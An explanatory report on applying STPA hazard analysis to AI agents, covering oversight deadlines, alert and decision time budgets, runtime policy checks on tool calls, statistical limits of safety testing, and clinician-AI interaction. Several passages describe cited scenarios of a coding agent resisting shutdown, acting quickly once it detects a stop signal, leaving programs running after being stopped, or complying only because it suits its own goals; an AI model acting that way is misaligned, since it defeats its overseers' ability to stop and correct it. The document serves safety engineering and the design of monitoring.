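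Inverting the paper's UCAs for the coding agent gives some constraints that are easier to apply than others. One UCA is that the agent keeps writing code after the engineer has told it to stop. The inverted constraint is that the agent must stop writing code when the engineer tells it to, and anyone can find that instruction in the session record. Another UCA is that the agent runs commands beyond the scope of its task. The inverted constraint is that the agent must run only commands within that scope, which is harder to apply because the scope may be unclear. An engineer given this constraint can ask a colleague what the scope includes, but an AI model may decide for itself and get it wrong. A list of permitted commands and folders would make the constraint easier to check.

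Some constraints derived from analysing an AI model apply to the software around it. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a tool that uses a large language model for hazard analysis. The model is one of the controllers, and its commands include generating hazards and constraints. Going through the types of unsafe action revealed problems such as unlogged calls to the model and results from different versions of it. The resulting constraints require an audit log and a fixed model version, which the surrounding program can provide regardless of how the model behaves.

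Controller constraints also do not cover a controller's reasons for acting. Barrett and colleagues imagine an AI agent that flags conversations about bomb threats, as expected, but only because it has decided that doing so serves its own goals. The agent satisfies a constraint on its flagging, but its record so far would not show what it will do when the instructions and its goals diverge.

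## How does a constraint lead to a particular mitigation?

CC-1 sets a deadline for the oversight team to stop the coding agent, but it doesn't specify what the company should build or change so that the team can meet it. To find a mitigation, analysts have to ask why a controller would break the constraint, because the right mitigation depends on the cause.

Leveson and Thomas give an example from the University of Graz, where a flight simulator had the same pedals as the real aircraft, but the pedals often broke in the simulator and not in the aircraft. Inverting the problem would give a constraint such as "pilots must not press the pedals too hard", which the university could try to meet with training or stronger pedals. But the cause was missing feedback. A real aircraft's nose dips slightly as it stops. The simulator didn't show this movement, so pilots braked harder and for longer than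 they needed to. The best solution was to improve the simulator's software.

### Where loss scenarios come from

In step four, analysts go around the control loop and ask what could go wrong in each part of it. The scenarios below come from the handbook, and the mitigations are illustrations:

| Source of the problem | Loss scenario for the brakes | Mitigation it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty decision rule | The crew sees a fault warning but leaves the brake unit on, because the procedures do not tell them to switch it off | Change the rule, here by rewriting the procedure |
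| Wrong process model | The measured wheel speed briefly drops to zero during a skid, and the brake unit wrongly concludes that the aircraft has stopped | Change how the controller interprets its information, for example by checking a second measurement |
| Missing or late feedback | Filtering delays the wheel-speed signal, so the brake unit registers the touchdown too late | Provide faster or additional feedback |
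| Command not carried out | The brake unit sends the command, but a wiring error keeps it from reaching the brakes | Add a backup path, or a check that the command arrived |
| Process not responding | An earlier command put the brakes into a mode that bypasses the brake unit | Change the process, or control it by other means |

A mitigation for one cause may do nothing about another. Faster feedback would not help if the wiring were faulty. Likewise, faster alerts would not help in two of the coding agent scenarios that Carlucci and colleagues include. In one, shutting down the agent requires its cooperation, which calls for a way to end the session from outside. In the other, programs the agent has started keep running after it stops, which calls for a stop command that also covers those programs.

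For security, Leveson and Thomas also ask how an adversary could cause a scenario, for example by faking the wheel-speed signal. With an AI agent, the controlled process may act like an adversary. In one of Carlucci and colleagues' scenarios, the process detects the stop signal and quickly acts before the shutdown is complete. A mitigation would have to work without giving the agent advance notice.

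### Starting with broad scenarios

Working through every cause of every unsafe action can produce a very long list of loss scenarios. Carlucci and colleagues used a language model to help generate about 250. They found these far too detailed for their simple control structure, so they had a second copy of the model group them into 35 general scenarios.

Thomas (2024), in *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios*, recommends working in the opposite direction. Analysts start with a few broad scenarios, look for solutions, and add detail only where they haven't found one. Each broad scenario places the problem in a different part of the control loop. For the Mars Polar Lander, where the unsafe action was shutting down the engines in the air, they are:

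1. The software receives correct information that the lander is in the air, but shuts down the engines anyway.
2. The feedback does not show that the lander is in the air.
3. The software does not send a shutdown command, but the lander receives one.
4. The engines do not receive a shutdown command, but shut down anyway.

The accident fits the second scenario. Analysts explain it by considering causes with and without a component failure. If the touchdown sensors worked as specified, something other than a landing must have triggered them, which suggests the movement of the legs as they unfolded. The analysts don't need to know about this movement in advance. Thomas expects many of the answers to come from specialists, and here the engineers who had run the mechanical tests could have told the analysts about it.

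Sometimes a broad scenario is enough to find a solution. For example, ignoring the touchdown sensors until the lander is near the ground would deal with any false signal higher up, whatever caused it.

Thomas provides a version of the four scenarios for each type of unsafe control action. The version for late commands can be compared with the scenarios that Carlucci and colleagues link to UCA-4.3a, the late kill command:

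| Part of the loop | Broad scenario | Scenarios linked to UCA-4.3a |
|---|---|---|
| Controller | It has the information in time but gives the command late | A slow internal procedure |
| Feedback | The information reaches the controller late | A delayed signal, or one buried in routine data |
| Control path | The controller gives the command in time, but it arrives late | None |
| Controlled process | The command arrives in time, but the process responds late | Automated systems have already picked up the harmful output |

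The empty cell shows a gap. The paper includes scenarios that would fit there, such as one in which the command has to go through another controller, but it links them to other unsafe actions.

Thomas, who helped to develop the procedure, reports that it has found previously overlooked scenarios in every project that used it, including work on nuclear power, aircraft and software. The slides do not give the number or severity of these scenarios. The disadvantages listed in the slides are that the procedure has more rules and takes longer to learn.

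### The condition between a scenario and its mitigation

Once analysts have identified a scenario in which a constraint could be broken, they write a scenario constraint, a condition that would prevent that scenario. For the delayed wheel-speed signal, the scenario constraint might be "the brake unit must receive the touchdown signal within a set time of touchdown". To meet this constraint, engineers could reduce the filtering or add a second sensor.

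The scenario constraint gives engineers a time limit they can test, whichever solution they choose, whereas an instruction to "reduce the filtering" would not specify by how much.

Eclipse's *RAFIA STPA Procedure*, a set of instructions for applying STPA to software, requires analysts to link every applicable scenario to at least one constraint. They can reuse a controller constraint that already deals with the scenario, but they have to explain how it does so. These explanations are worth checking because a constraint may only restate the goal that the scenario prevents the controller from meeting. For example, C-3 requires the brake unit to brake within a set time of touchdown. If a delayed signal prevents the unit from braking in time, citing C-3 would repeat that requirement without dealing with the delay.

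### Which mitigations to consider first

Several mitigations may satisfy the same constraint. Leveson and Thomas advise designers to eliminate a hazard if they can, and otherwise to control or reduce it. The glossary of the Eclipse Trustable Software Framework divides this into four options. In the table, they are applied to the risk that the coding agent uses a password its task does not require to change a live system. The examples are illustrations, although the first, second and fourth would help to satisfy constraints in Carlucci and colleagues' paper:

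| Order | Option | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Eliminate the condition | Keep passwords for live systems out of the agent's reach |
| 2 | Control it in advance | Check the agent's access as its task changes, and withdraw what it no longer needs before it can use it |
| 3 | Detect and correct it | Stop the session when the agent obtains such a password |
| 4 | Limit the harm | Cancel the password and restore the settings the agent changed |

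One reason for this order is that the later options depend on more things going right. If the agent can't reach the password, nobody has to notice anything. The third option requires a monitor to recognise the problem, a person to act on the alert and a command to take effect, all in time. By the fourth, the agent has already made changes, and some harm, such as leaked data, cannot be undone.

Elimination also has a drawback, since an agent without access to live systems cannot repair them. Designers can use the order to decide what to consider first, but not to decide whether a mitigation's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. They may also still need the other options after choosing the first because, as the Eclipse glossary points out, a design that removes a risk on paper may be built incorrectly or contain an undiscovered flaw.

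### Three mitigations for the coding agent

If the agent needs access to live systems, the company cannot rely on elimination alone and has to be able to stop a session. The oversight team could break CC-1 in two of Carlucci and colleagues' scenarios. In the first, a signal reaches the team late. In the second, the team knows it should act, but the organisation's decision process takes too long.

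The paper does not derive mitigations for these scenarios. The constraints and mitigations below are illustrations, with "CSC" as the label for a scenario constraint, following Eclipse:

| Loss scenario | Scenario constraint | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| LS-1: Delayed feedback | CSC-1: The team must receive an alert within F minutes of a session first meeting a stop criterion | M-1: A monitor checks sessions as they run and sends live alerts |
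| LS-2: Slow internal procedure | CSC-2: The team must decide whether to stop the session within D minutes of receiving the alert | M-2: The person on duty has the authority to stop a session without prior approval |
| LS-2: Slow internal procedure | CSC-3: The session must not continue for more than D minutes after an alert unless the team has decided to let it | M-3: Software pauses the session if nobody answers the alert within D minutes |

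Instead of adopting M-2, the company could satisfy CSC-2 by keeping the approval step and making sure that a manager is always available to give approval. This would protect better against hasty decisions, but it would rely on another person who might not answer.

M-2 allows someone to act quickly but doesn't ensure that they will. The person on duty may be dealing with another alert or be away from their desk. M-3 covers this case, using software rather than a person to enforce the limit.

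M-3 is a fallback for when the team fails to give the command, so it doesn't strictly satisfy CC-1, which requires the team itself to give it. The justification for M-3 is SC-6b, another of Carlucci and colleagues' constraints. It requires the system to detect when an agent is working faster than its overseers can respond, and then either slow the agent down or hold back its output. A pause is an extreme way of slowing it down.

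### Can the team meet the deadline?

CC-1 only requires the team to give the command within T, but the command prevents nothing until the agent has stopped. The full time budget therefore has three parts:

feedback + decision + execution ≤ T

Feedback time runs from when the session first meets a stop criterion to when the team finds out. Decision time runs from then until the team gives the command, and execution time is how long the command takes to take effect. In Thomas's table, the three parts correspond respectively to the feedback, the controller, and the control path together with the controlled process.

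Published figures from OpenAI give a sense of scale for two of them. For feedback, Carlucci and colleagues cite a delay of about 30 minutes from OpenAI's March 2026 description of how it monitors its internal coding agents. For execution, OpenAI described its safeguards for training and using models in *Managing frontier AI risk* that November. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), they include a system that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Neither account presents its figure as a result of STPA. If the decision takes ten minutes, which is an assumption, the budget is:

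| Part | Time | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | 1,800 seconds | 73.9% |
| Decision | 600 seconds | 24.6% |
| Execution | 35 seconds | 1.4% |
| **Total** | **2,435 seconds** | |

The total is just over 40 minutes. Even a stop mechanism that worked instantly would shorten it by only 1.4%, so a company with these delays should work on its alerts and decisions first.

Neither published figure measures exactly what the budget needs. The 30 minutes run from the end of an interaction to human review, whereas the clock in CC-1 starts when the session first meets a stop criterion. If an agent meets one five minutes into a two-hour run and the review comes 30 minutes after the run ends, feedback takes 2 hours and 25 minutes, and the session is already over. The total of 2,435 seconds is therefore close to a best case. The 35 seconds apply to research jobs, so using the figure for an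 agent that works on the company's code is another assumption. Programs the agent has already started may also keep running after the model's output is stopped.

Decisions can take longer than ten minutes as well. In its August 2026 account, OpenAI said staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert from its monitoring is false. Using 30 minutes instead of the assumed ten would raise the total to 3,635 seconds, or about an hour. Like M-3, the rule makes a pause the default when there is doubt, but it relies on people to carry it out.

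With M-1, M-2 and M-3, the company might aim for feedback within two minutes and a decision within five (both numbers are invented). The total would fall to 455 seconds, which is short enough for a T of ten minutes. Live alerts would account for about 85% of the time saved.

For some criteria, the company could automate the response so that nobody has to make a decision. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI automatically stops a training job if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. This is easier to automate than a response to suspicious-looking code, because a model in training is supposed to have no internet access.

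If the agent could cause the harm in less than 35 seconds, no improvement to alerts or decisions would be enough with this stop mechanism. The company would need a mitigation higher in the order of preference, such as removing the agent's access. It could also hold back the agent's output until someone has checked it, as SC-6b allows. This would leave the delays unchanged but increase T, because the agent's changes would not take effect immediately.

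### Mitigations can cause new hazards

Each mitigation adds behaviour that analysts need to examine. For example, an aircraft's anti-skid function releases the brakes in pulses so that the wheels don't lock. It detects a skid partly by the wheels turning slowly, but they also turn slowly when the aircraft is taxiing, so the function could release the brakes when the crew needs them. Leveson and Thomas add a constraint that prohibits this. The anti-skid function also causes the wrong process model in the first table, because it can make the measured wheel speed drop briefly to zero.

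M-3 needs the same treatment. It issues a command, "pause", so analysts can go through the four types of unsafe control action:

| Type | Unsafe control action by M-3 |
|---|---|
| Not given | It does not pause a session that has met a stop criterion and that nobody has reviewed |
| Given | It pauses a session that is working safely, or one that is halfway through changing a live system |
| Wrong time or order | It pauses a session more than T minutes after the session first met a stop criterion |
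| Wrong duration | It ends the pause before anyone has reviewed the session |

The next step is to ask why these would happen. M-3 might fail to pause a dangerous session because the monitor never raised an alert, so M-3 depends on M-1. It might also fail because someone closed the alert without reading it.

Staff would be more likely to do this if most alerts were false. Carlucci and colleagues describe how people exposed to repeated false alarms can gradually stop responding to real ones, and how an unnecessary intervention can damage trust and make people less willing to issue or obey the next command. Each needless pause by M-3 would interrupt an engineer's work and give them a reason to want alerts closed quickly.

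The number of alerts therefore matters. OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents produced about 1,000 moderate-severity escalations in five months, or six or seven a day, according to Carlucci and colleagues. One person could probably review that many. But in the monitoring process they describe, a second stage removes most of the first stage's alerts before anyone sees them. If the company made M-1 faster by skipping that stage, the team would have to deal with the false alerts itself, which could slow its decisions.

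Leveson and Thomas describe a similar case at an aircraft manufacturer, taken from a thesis by Nathaniel Peper. The company was introducing large automated vehicles that workers drove around a factory by remote control. Scanners were supposed to stop a vehicle before it hit anything. Workers elsewhere in the company had already bypassed such scanners when malfunctions put them behind schedule. The next driver might not know that the scanners were off.

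One mitigation proposed for the vehicles was to let workers turn the scanners off, with lights or a sound to warn everyone nearby, rather than simply tell them to leave the scanners on. Another option considered was to make the motors stop when they met resistance. This could prevent an injury or make it less serious, though it would not prevent a vehicle from coming too close to someone.

The equivalent for M-3 would be to let staff close an alert without a full review, but require them to give a reason and make the decision visible to the rest of the team. The company could also have M-3 wait for a safe point before pausing a session that is changing a live system, if the wait fits within T.

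Codethink's *Building on STPA* describes how the software company applied Eclipse's STPA-based process to its own safety monitor, a program that controls an external "mitigation of last resort". Codethink treats the resulting constraints as statements to test on the real system. If a test fails, either the software is misbehaving or the analysis was wrong.

### When to stop, and what to do with the remaining risk

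Analysing mitigations leads to more mitigations, which also need analysis. For example, requiring a reason for each closed alert takes time that the team may need for the next alert. Thomas's procedure limits the work on any one scenario, because analysts stop adding detail once they have found a solution. Leveson and Thomas say that the whole process should continue until the design has "adequately" dealt with all the hazards, which leaves analysts to judge when to stop.

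Eclipse gives a more definite rule for ending one round of analysis. The analysts must complete all ten steps of its procedure, including linking scenarios to constraints, and get two independent reviews, one from someone who knows STPA and one from someone who knows the subject. A team can check whether it has met these conditions, but meeting them shows only that it has dealt with the scenarios it found.

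Designers will not be able to eliminate or adequately control some scenarios. Leveson and Thomas say designers must tell the people who will operate the system about these scenarios, so that they can put their own controls in place. They don't recommend this as a substitute for good design, and they criticise projects that discover flaws late and then expect operators to catch the resulting problems.

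One remaining risk is that the coding agent does something harmful that no stop criterion describes. The designers could tell the oversight team which kinds of harm the criteria cover, and the team could then require an engineer to watch any session that might cause other kinds. When the software will become part of another company's product, Eclipse has analysts record what they assume that company will do, since it may be the only one able to control the risk.

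Operators also need to know when an assumption has stopped being true. Leveson and Thomas recommend using the analysis to derive warning signs, which they call leading indicators. M-2 depends on the person on duty being able to reach a decision within D minutes, so the company could track how long decisions take and how often M-3 is needed. Carlucci and colleagues suggest similar measures, including the delay between an alert and an intervention and the share of the agent's activity that monitoring covers.

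Planned changes require a new hazard analysis even if none of these measures has worsened. If the company replaces the agent with a faster model, the new agent may need less time to cause the same harm. T would then be shorter, and a team that responds as quickly as before could miss the deadline.

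## How can a constraint be enforced when the AI's behaviour cannot be guaranteed?

Many controller constraints require that something never happen. Since an AI model has no written rules to check, engineers can usually only measure how often it meets such a constraint.

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, measured how often an AI agent that handles airline bookings broke the airline's rules. They put the rules in the agent's instructions and gave it 50 tasks with simulated customers. The agent broke at least one checkable rule in 52% of the tasks when running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and in 20% when running on the newer GPT-5. Both models are now out of date, and current ones may well do better. But a lower rate may not be enough. If a single incident could leak its patient database, a company may need to rule the action out completely.

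### Three places for a mitigation

One of the airline's rules is that the agent must not cancel a flight the customer has already taken. The company could put a mitigation inside the model, around it or in the task:

| Place | Mitigation | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the model | Train the model to follow the rule, or state the rule in its instructions | The agent usually complies |
| Around the model | Have the booking software check the flight's status before it accepts a cancellation | The agent cannot cancel such a flight, if the check and the flight data are correct |
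| In the task | Take away the cancellation tool and have staff handle cancellations | The agent cannot cancel any flight, though staff could still make the mistake |

Removing the tool comes closest to elimination, the first choice in the usual order of preference.

A mitigation around the model can still depend on a model. Many developers use a second language model as a judge that looks for unsafe actions. Hong and colleagues call this a neural guardrail, and they call a fixed check in program code a symbolic guardrail. A judge also makes mistakes. If the agent breaks a rule in 1% of tasks, the judge misses 1% of violations, and the two kinds of error are unrelated, only 0.01% of tasks end in an undetected violation. But Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that safeguards that share an underlying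 model can all fail at once.

Bensalem and colleagues also argue that no single check can cover everything, because some of the necessary information arrives late. In their example, a care robot plans to visit three rooms. Software can compare the plan with the instructions before the robot sets off, but it can't yet detect that one room will be closed for a medical procedure. Detecting the closure requires a second check once information about the state of the building is available, and avoiding people in the corridor requires a third while the robot is moving.

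### The calendar agent

*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, by Aarya Doshi and colleagues, uses an adapted form of STPA to work out what a check around the model should enforce. Its example is an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar, using three tools that list events, change an event and send an email.

The user adds an appointment at noon the next day for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, but already has a meeting with a colleague, Bob, at that time. The agent offers to move the meeting to 3 p.m., and the user agrees. The agent then notifies colleagues in an email that reveals the appointment. Nobody has attacked the system, and each tool has worked as intended.

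To anticipate such problems, Doshi and colleagues list the people the agent affects and what they value, then turn each value into a loss. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak of private information. The other attendees value timely communication, so another loss is late notice of a change. From the behaviour that could cause these losses, the researchers derive two requirements:

- **REQ1:** Notification emails must include only essential event details (time, location, title and description). They must not include private information, such as personal reasons for the change, unless the user explicitly authorises it.
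- **REQ2:** Whenever the agent changes an event, it must promptly notify all the other attendees.

The approach builds on *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025), an earlier adaptation of STPA by some of the same researchers. The calendar paper derives its requirements from losses without a full table of unsafe control actions. That table might have added cases that REQ1 and REQ2 don't cover, such as the agent announcing a change it never made.

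A program cannot check REQ1 directly, because someone has to interpret "private" and "essential". Doshi and colleagues therefore turn the requirements into more precise specifications:

- **SPEC1:** All details of an event are private to people who are not attending it. Anything derived from private information is at least as private. Users may explicitly confirm privacy labels. Each email must leave out data that is private to its recipient.
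- **SPEC2:** Each change to an event must be directly followed by one email to every attendee.

SPEC1 doesn't require anyone to recognise that the appointment is sensitive. Bob isn't attending, so the title must not be disclosed to him, whatever it says. A language model checking the email might not detect the problem if the title were less explicit.

To enforce the specifications, a program separate from the agent would intercept each tool call before it took effect. Doshi and colleagues sort its rules into four tiers:

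| Tier | What the program does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Blocklist | Refuses the action | Sending private data in an email |
| Mustlist | Requires the action | Emailing each attendee once after a change |
| Allowlist | Allows the action without asking the user | Sending each attendee the first email after a change |
| Confirmation | Asks the user | Including private information in an email |

The program asks for confirmation only when the action is ambiguous or the stakes are high, so that users don't start ignoring the requests.

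The tiers can conflict. One cautious policy in the paper blocks all emails after the agent has listed the user's events. But the agent would normally have to list the events to find a clash, so this policy would also block the notifications that SPEC2 requires. Another option in the paper is to hide unrelated events from the model before it writes the email, which could satisfy both specifications.

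Even the new meeting time reveals something about the appointment, because the agent moved the meeting to make room for it. Read strictly, SPEC1 would make "moved to 3 p.m." private too, so someone has to decide that the new time is safe to share.

The program also needs information about which data is private and what each tool can do. Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that provides optional hints describing each tool. Doshi and colleagues propose compulsory labels for what a tool can do, how confidential its data is and whether its output is trustworthy. The program could then stop private data from reaching a tool that sends information outside the system, and ask the user about data labelled "unsure".

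The researchers tested the design in Alloy, a language for describing systems in formal logic. They described the tools, messages and labels in it, and defined a leak as private data reaching an unauthorised tool. Alloy's analyser then searched every possible sequence of steps up to a fixed length. Without the rules, it quickly found leaks. With them, it found none. The agent could still create an event, move it and email the participants, so the rules were not preventing leaks simply by blocking every email.

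### What the guarantee depends on

The Alloy result is about a simplified description of the system. Whether it holds for a real agent depends first on the accuracy of the labels. If a tool labels a private event as public, the program will let the event's details through without breaking any of its rules.

In March 2026, MCP's tool labels were not reliable enough to enforce a constraint. Model Context Protocol (2026) warned that a tool could label itself read-only and still delete files. Its maintainers advised developers who needed a guarantee to use network controls or sandboxing (running a program in a restricted environment). Proposed labels for trust and sensitivity were still in draft.

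Researchers have suggested ways to depend less on a tool's description of itself. Adam, Lu and colleagues, in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, analyse the tool's code and run it in a sandbox that checks its behaviour. *APPA* (2026) allows for tools with incomplete labels, and is designed so that any action it permits would still be permitted if the labels were complete.

The search in Alloy was also bounded, so it could not rule out a leak that takes more steps than the limit.

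Doshi and colleagues chose a narrow task because precise requirements are hard to write for an agent that can do almost anything. Hong and colleagues found the same pattern in a review of 80 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for agent safety and security. Only five had checkable rules for the agent as a whole, and all five were for agents with a specialised job. Most of the others had no explicit rules, and some had only goals such as "If user requests anything unsafe, do not fulfill".

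A coding agent that can run any command is much harder to restrict than the calendar agent. Blocking its email tool would achieve little if the agent could write a script to send the same data.

*Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) describes an approach that checks each proposed action against the current state of the system. It contrasts this with rules derived through STPA, which require designers to list the hazards in advance. Checking the current state helps when conditions change, but someone still has to decide which states and actions to forbid.

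Doshi and colleagues had not built the enforcement program when their paper appeared in January 2026, but other researchers have since built similar ones. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a program that blocks an email if both untrusted input and sensitive data have reached the model. No attack succeeded in five trials. *Kairos* (2026) refuses actions that its policy forbids, allows those that it permits and passes the rest to a second decision procedure. Kairos also relies on people to specify in advance which sources to trust.

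### How many rules can a program enforce?

Hong and two other authors of the calendar paper were among those who took up this question in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*. They classified the rules for three agents by whether a program could enforce them:

| Agent | Rules | Enforceable by a program |
|---|---|---|
| Airline bookings | 51 | 42 (82%) |
| In-car assistant | 18 | 17 (94%) |
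| Medical records | 57 | 34 (60%) |
| **Total** | **126** | **93 (74%)** |

The medical rules came from a language model and an automated STPA tool, without expert review. The STPA tool alone produced 5,138 candidate requirements, and the researchers used a small random sample of them.

Most of the enforceable rules needed only simple checks, such as whether a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. Five of the 93 required the program to track the flow of information or the order of actions, as SPEC1 and SPEC2 do. The calendar agent is therefore one of the harder cases.

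Without these checks, agents broke enforceable rules in 20% to 78% of tasks, depending on the model, the tools and whether the user was trying to provoke a violation. With them, there were no such violations, but this follows from the design, because the same checks were used to block violations and to count them.

The checks' effect on task completion is more informative. The in-car assistant completed 59% of its tasks without the checks and 72% with them. The airline agent running on GPT-5 went from 68% to 70%, which could be chance. Hong and colleagues suggest that the checks help because a blocked agent gets an error message explaining the problem and can try something else.

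*NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into checks on tool calls, had more mixed results. In an airline test, the checks reduced violations about 26-fold with one model and 12-fold with another, but the agent made only a third as many changes to bookings. Some of the missing changes would have broken the rules, but a low violation rate can also mean an agent is doing less of its job. In a retail test, the agent made as many changes with the checks as without them.

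*NOMOS* also shows how translating a policy into code can introduce a mistake. A rule about changing basic economy flights wrongly applied to requests that changed only the cabin. The reference rules contained the same mistake, so comparing the two sets of rules could not reveal it.

The remaining 33 rules in Hong and colleagues' study were mostly about tone, made-up information, following a procedure or using common sense. One forbids the airline agent from offering compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. A program could block the compensation tool until the customer types the word "compensation", but it would wrongly block a customer who writes "I want my money back". The company has to choose between enforcing a crude rule with a program and relying on the model to follow a better one.

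### What a clean test shows

When a constraint depends on the model, the main evidence is how the model behaves in tests. Suppose it breaks a rule in a proportion *p* of cases. The chance that *n* independent trials show no violation is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that reduces this chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If the true rate were higher than this, a completely clean test would happen less than 5% of the time. The following table applies the formula:

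| Trials without a violation | Upper bound on the violation rate | Violations per million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 58,000 |
| 520 | 0.57% | 5,700 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

The true rate may be far below the bound, or even zero, but the test cannot show that.

Whether a 0.1% violation rate is acceptable depends partly on how often the situation comes up and how much harm each violation would do. If an agent faces the situation 10,000 times a day, that rate means ten violations a day. If it comes up once a month, the same rate means about one violation every 83 years.

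Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test with no violations should change someone's beliefs. Suppose the violation rate is either 1% or 0.5%, and both seem equally likely at first. After 520 trials without a violation, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it falls only to about 44%. A test of this size therefore provides much weaker evidence about rare failures than about common ones.

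More skilful testing can provide stronger evidence from fewer trials. In one of Kaur's examples, a team of testers would get harmful output from 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones. A single failed attempt by this team is as informative as about 4,400 clean trials in an ordinary test for a rate of 0.1%. The 90% and 10% are invented, so a company would need evidence of how well its own testers can tell safe models from unsafe ones.

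### Do the tests resemble real use?

The 3/*n* formula assumes that the trials are independent and representative of real use. Both assumptions are hard to meet when testing agents. Bensalem and colleagues note that each step an agent takes depends on what came before. If 3,000 actions come from only 30 sessions, counting them as 30 trials is safer and raises the upper bound from 0.1% to 9.5%.

Developers also count trials in different ways. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined AI developers' reported results with few or no failures. An OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task, while an Anthropic result counted tasks with up to 30 attempts at each. These counts measure different things, so they cannot be used interchangeably in the same formula. If a company reports "0%" without the number of trials, readers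 cannot calculate a bound.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues reuse real conversations to make tests more representative. They take the beginning of a past conversation, with identifying details removed, and have a new model write the next response. The model is also less likely to recognise that it is being tested, which could change its behaviour. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the study used about 1.3 million conversations. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at real usage data.

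According to a summary of the study, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of change 92% of the time when the rate of a type of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Forecasts based on deliberately difficult prompts were right 54% of the time.

Outside testers don't have a company's private conversations, but public ones can give a rough estimate. OpenAI found that 95% of estimates from WildChat, a public collection of conversations, were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. With an estimate of 0.1%, the real rate could therefore be anywhere from about 0.01% to 1.1%. That may be enough to spot a common problem, but not to show that a model meets a strict limit.

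In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) address failures too rare to appear in a test. They estimate the probability that each test question will produce a harmful answer, even if the model nearly always refuses. They then use the pattern among the ten highest probabilities to predict the highest probability in a much larger set of questions.

When the method used 900 questions to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of its forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. But across tests of the worst question, it underestimated the risk 34% of the time. It also assumes that the test questions and the real ones come from the same distribution. An attacker who adapts to the model, or a new use for the model, would break that assumption.

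### Constraints on data and training

Testing can show that a model breaks a constraint too often, but developers still have to find out why. The cause may lie in how they trained the model. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with machine learning. All but two analysed only the system's operation, not its development.

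DeepSTPA, an extension of STPA, adds the developers to the control structure, so choosing training scenarios or setting a model's goals becomes a control action that can be unsafe. It also divides the model into its internal layers so that analysts can look for causes inside it.

Qi and colleagues applied the method to an automatic emergency braking system trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good actions. One unsafe control action is that the developer designs an incomplete reward function, for example by leaving out a secondary goal. The model can also wrongly estimate which action will bring the highest reward. Possible causes include too few useful rewards during training and poor handling of new situations. The resulting requirements include adding rewards that guide the model and using more varied training data.

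Some of the unsafe actions in DeepSTPA would not meet the handbook's definition. The model's misjudgement, for example, is a cause of a wrong braking command, so it belongs among the loss scenarios. The requirements also list techniques without specifying the results those techniques must achieve. A developer could use more varied data and the car could still fail to brake for a cyclist at night.

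Qi and colleagues rate DeepSTPA as more comprehensive than ordinary STPA, but more expensive and more difficult. These ratings are their own and don't measure whether the additional requirements make the braking system safer.

In *UniSTPA*, Kou, Lyu and colleagues (2025) extended the same idea to a motorway driving system, from gathering information to using the finished model on the road. For example, the system may fail to detect small objects such as debris. Possible causes include too few examples in the training data, poor labelling and an unsuitable network design. They therefore require a dedicated dataset and labelling standards, as well as a network that can detect small objects at different scales.

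They also add mitigations around the model. Three monitors check the car's motion, its perception of the road and its planned path. Depending on the danger, the system can prompt the driver to take over, reduce its performance, activate additional safety functions or shut down. If training doesn't fix the problem, these responses could limit the harm, provided the monitors detect the problem.

Kou and colleagues leave statistical guarantees to future work. Developers would first have to decide how often the system may miss a small object, and at what distance. They could then test the trained system against that limit on roads and in weather similar to those in real use.

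## What mitigations has STPA produced for AI in medicine and other sectors?

Developers who cannot guarantee a model's output can have a person check it. According to *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* (Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp, 2026), current regulations require a healthcare professional to verify an AI system's diagnosis before passing it on to the patient. The researchers used STPA to work out how this check could fail and how the software could support it.

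### Constraints on a clinician's trust

The system they analysed consists of a clinician, software that suggests diagnoses from patient data, and a module that explains the suggestions. They left out poor data and faulty algorithms to concentrate on how the clinician and the software work together. Their four losses include harm to the patient and clinicians losing trust in the software. From these they derived five hazards and five constraints:

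| Hazard | System-level constraint |
|---|---|
| H-1: The clinician relies too heavily on the system | SC-1: The clinician must not rely too heavily on it |
| H-2: The clinician is biased against algorithms | SC-2: The clinician must avoid this bias |
| H-3: The system's explanations are inconsistent or unclear | SC-3: Explanations must be consistent and clear |
| H-4: Communication between clinician and system breaks down | SC-4: Communication must be seamless and clear |
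| H-5: The clinician's understanding does not match the system's output | SC-5: The clinician's understanding must align with the output |

Each constraint inverts its hazard almost word for word, so it is just as vague. "Too heavily" in SC-1 sets no observable limit. A clinician who accepts 95% of the suggestions may be trusting the software blindly, or the software may be right 95% of the time. A clinician who tries to satisfy SC-1 by rejecting more suggestions could then violate SC-2.

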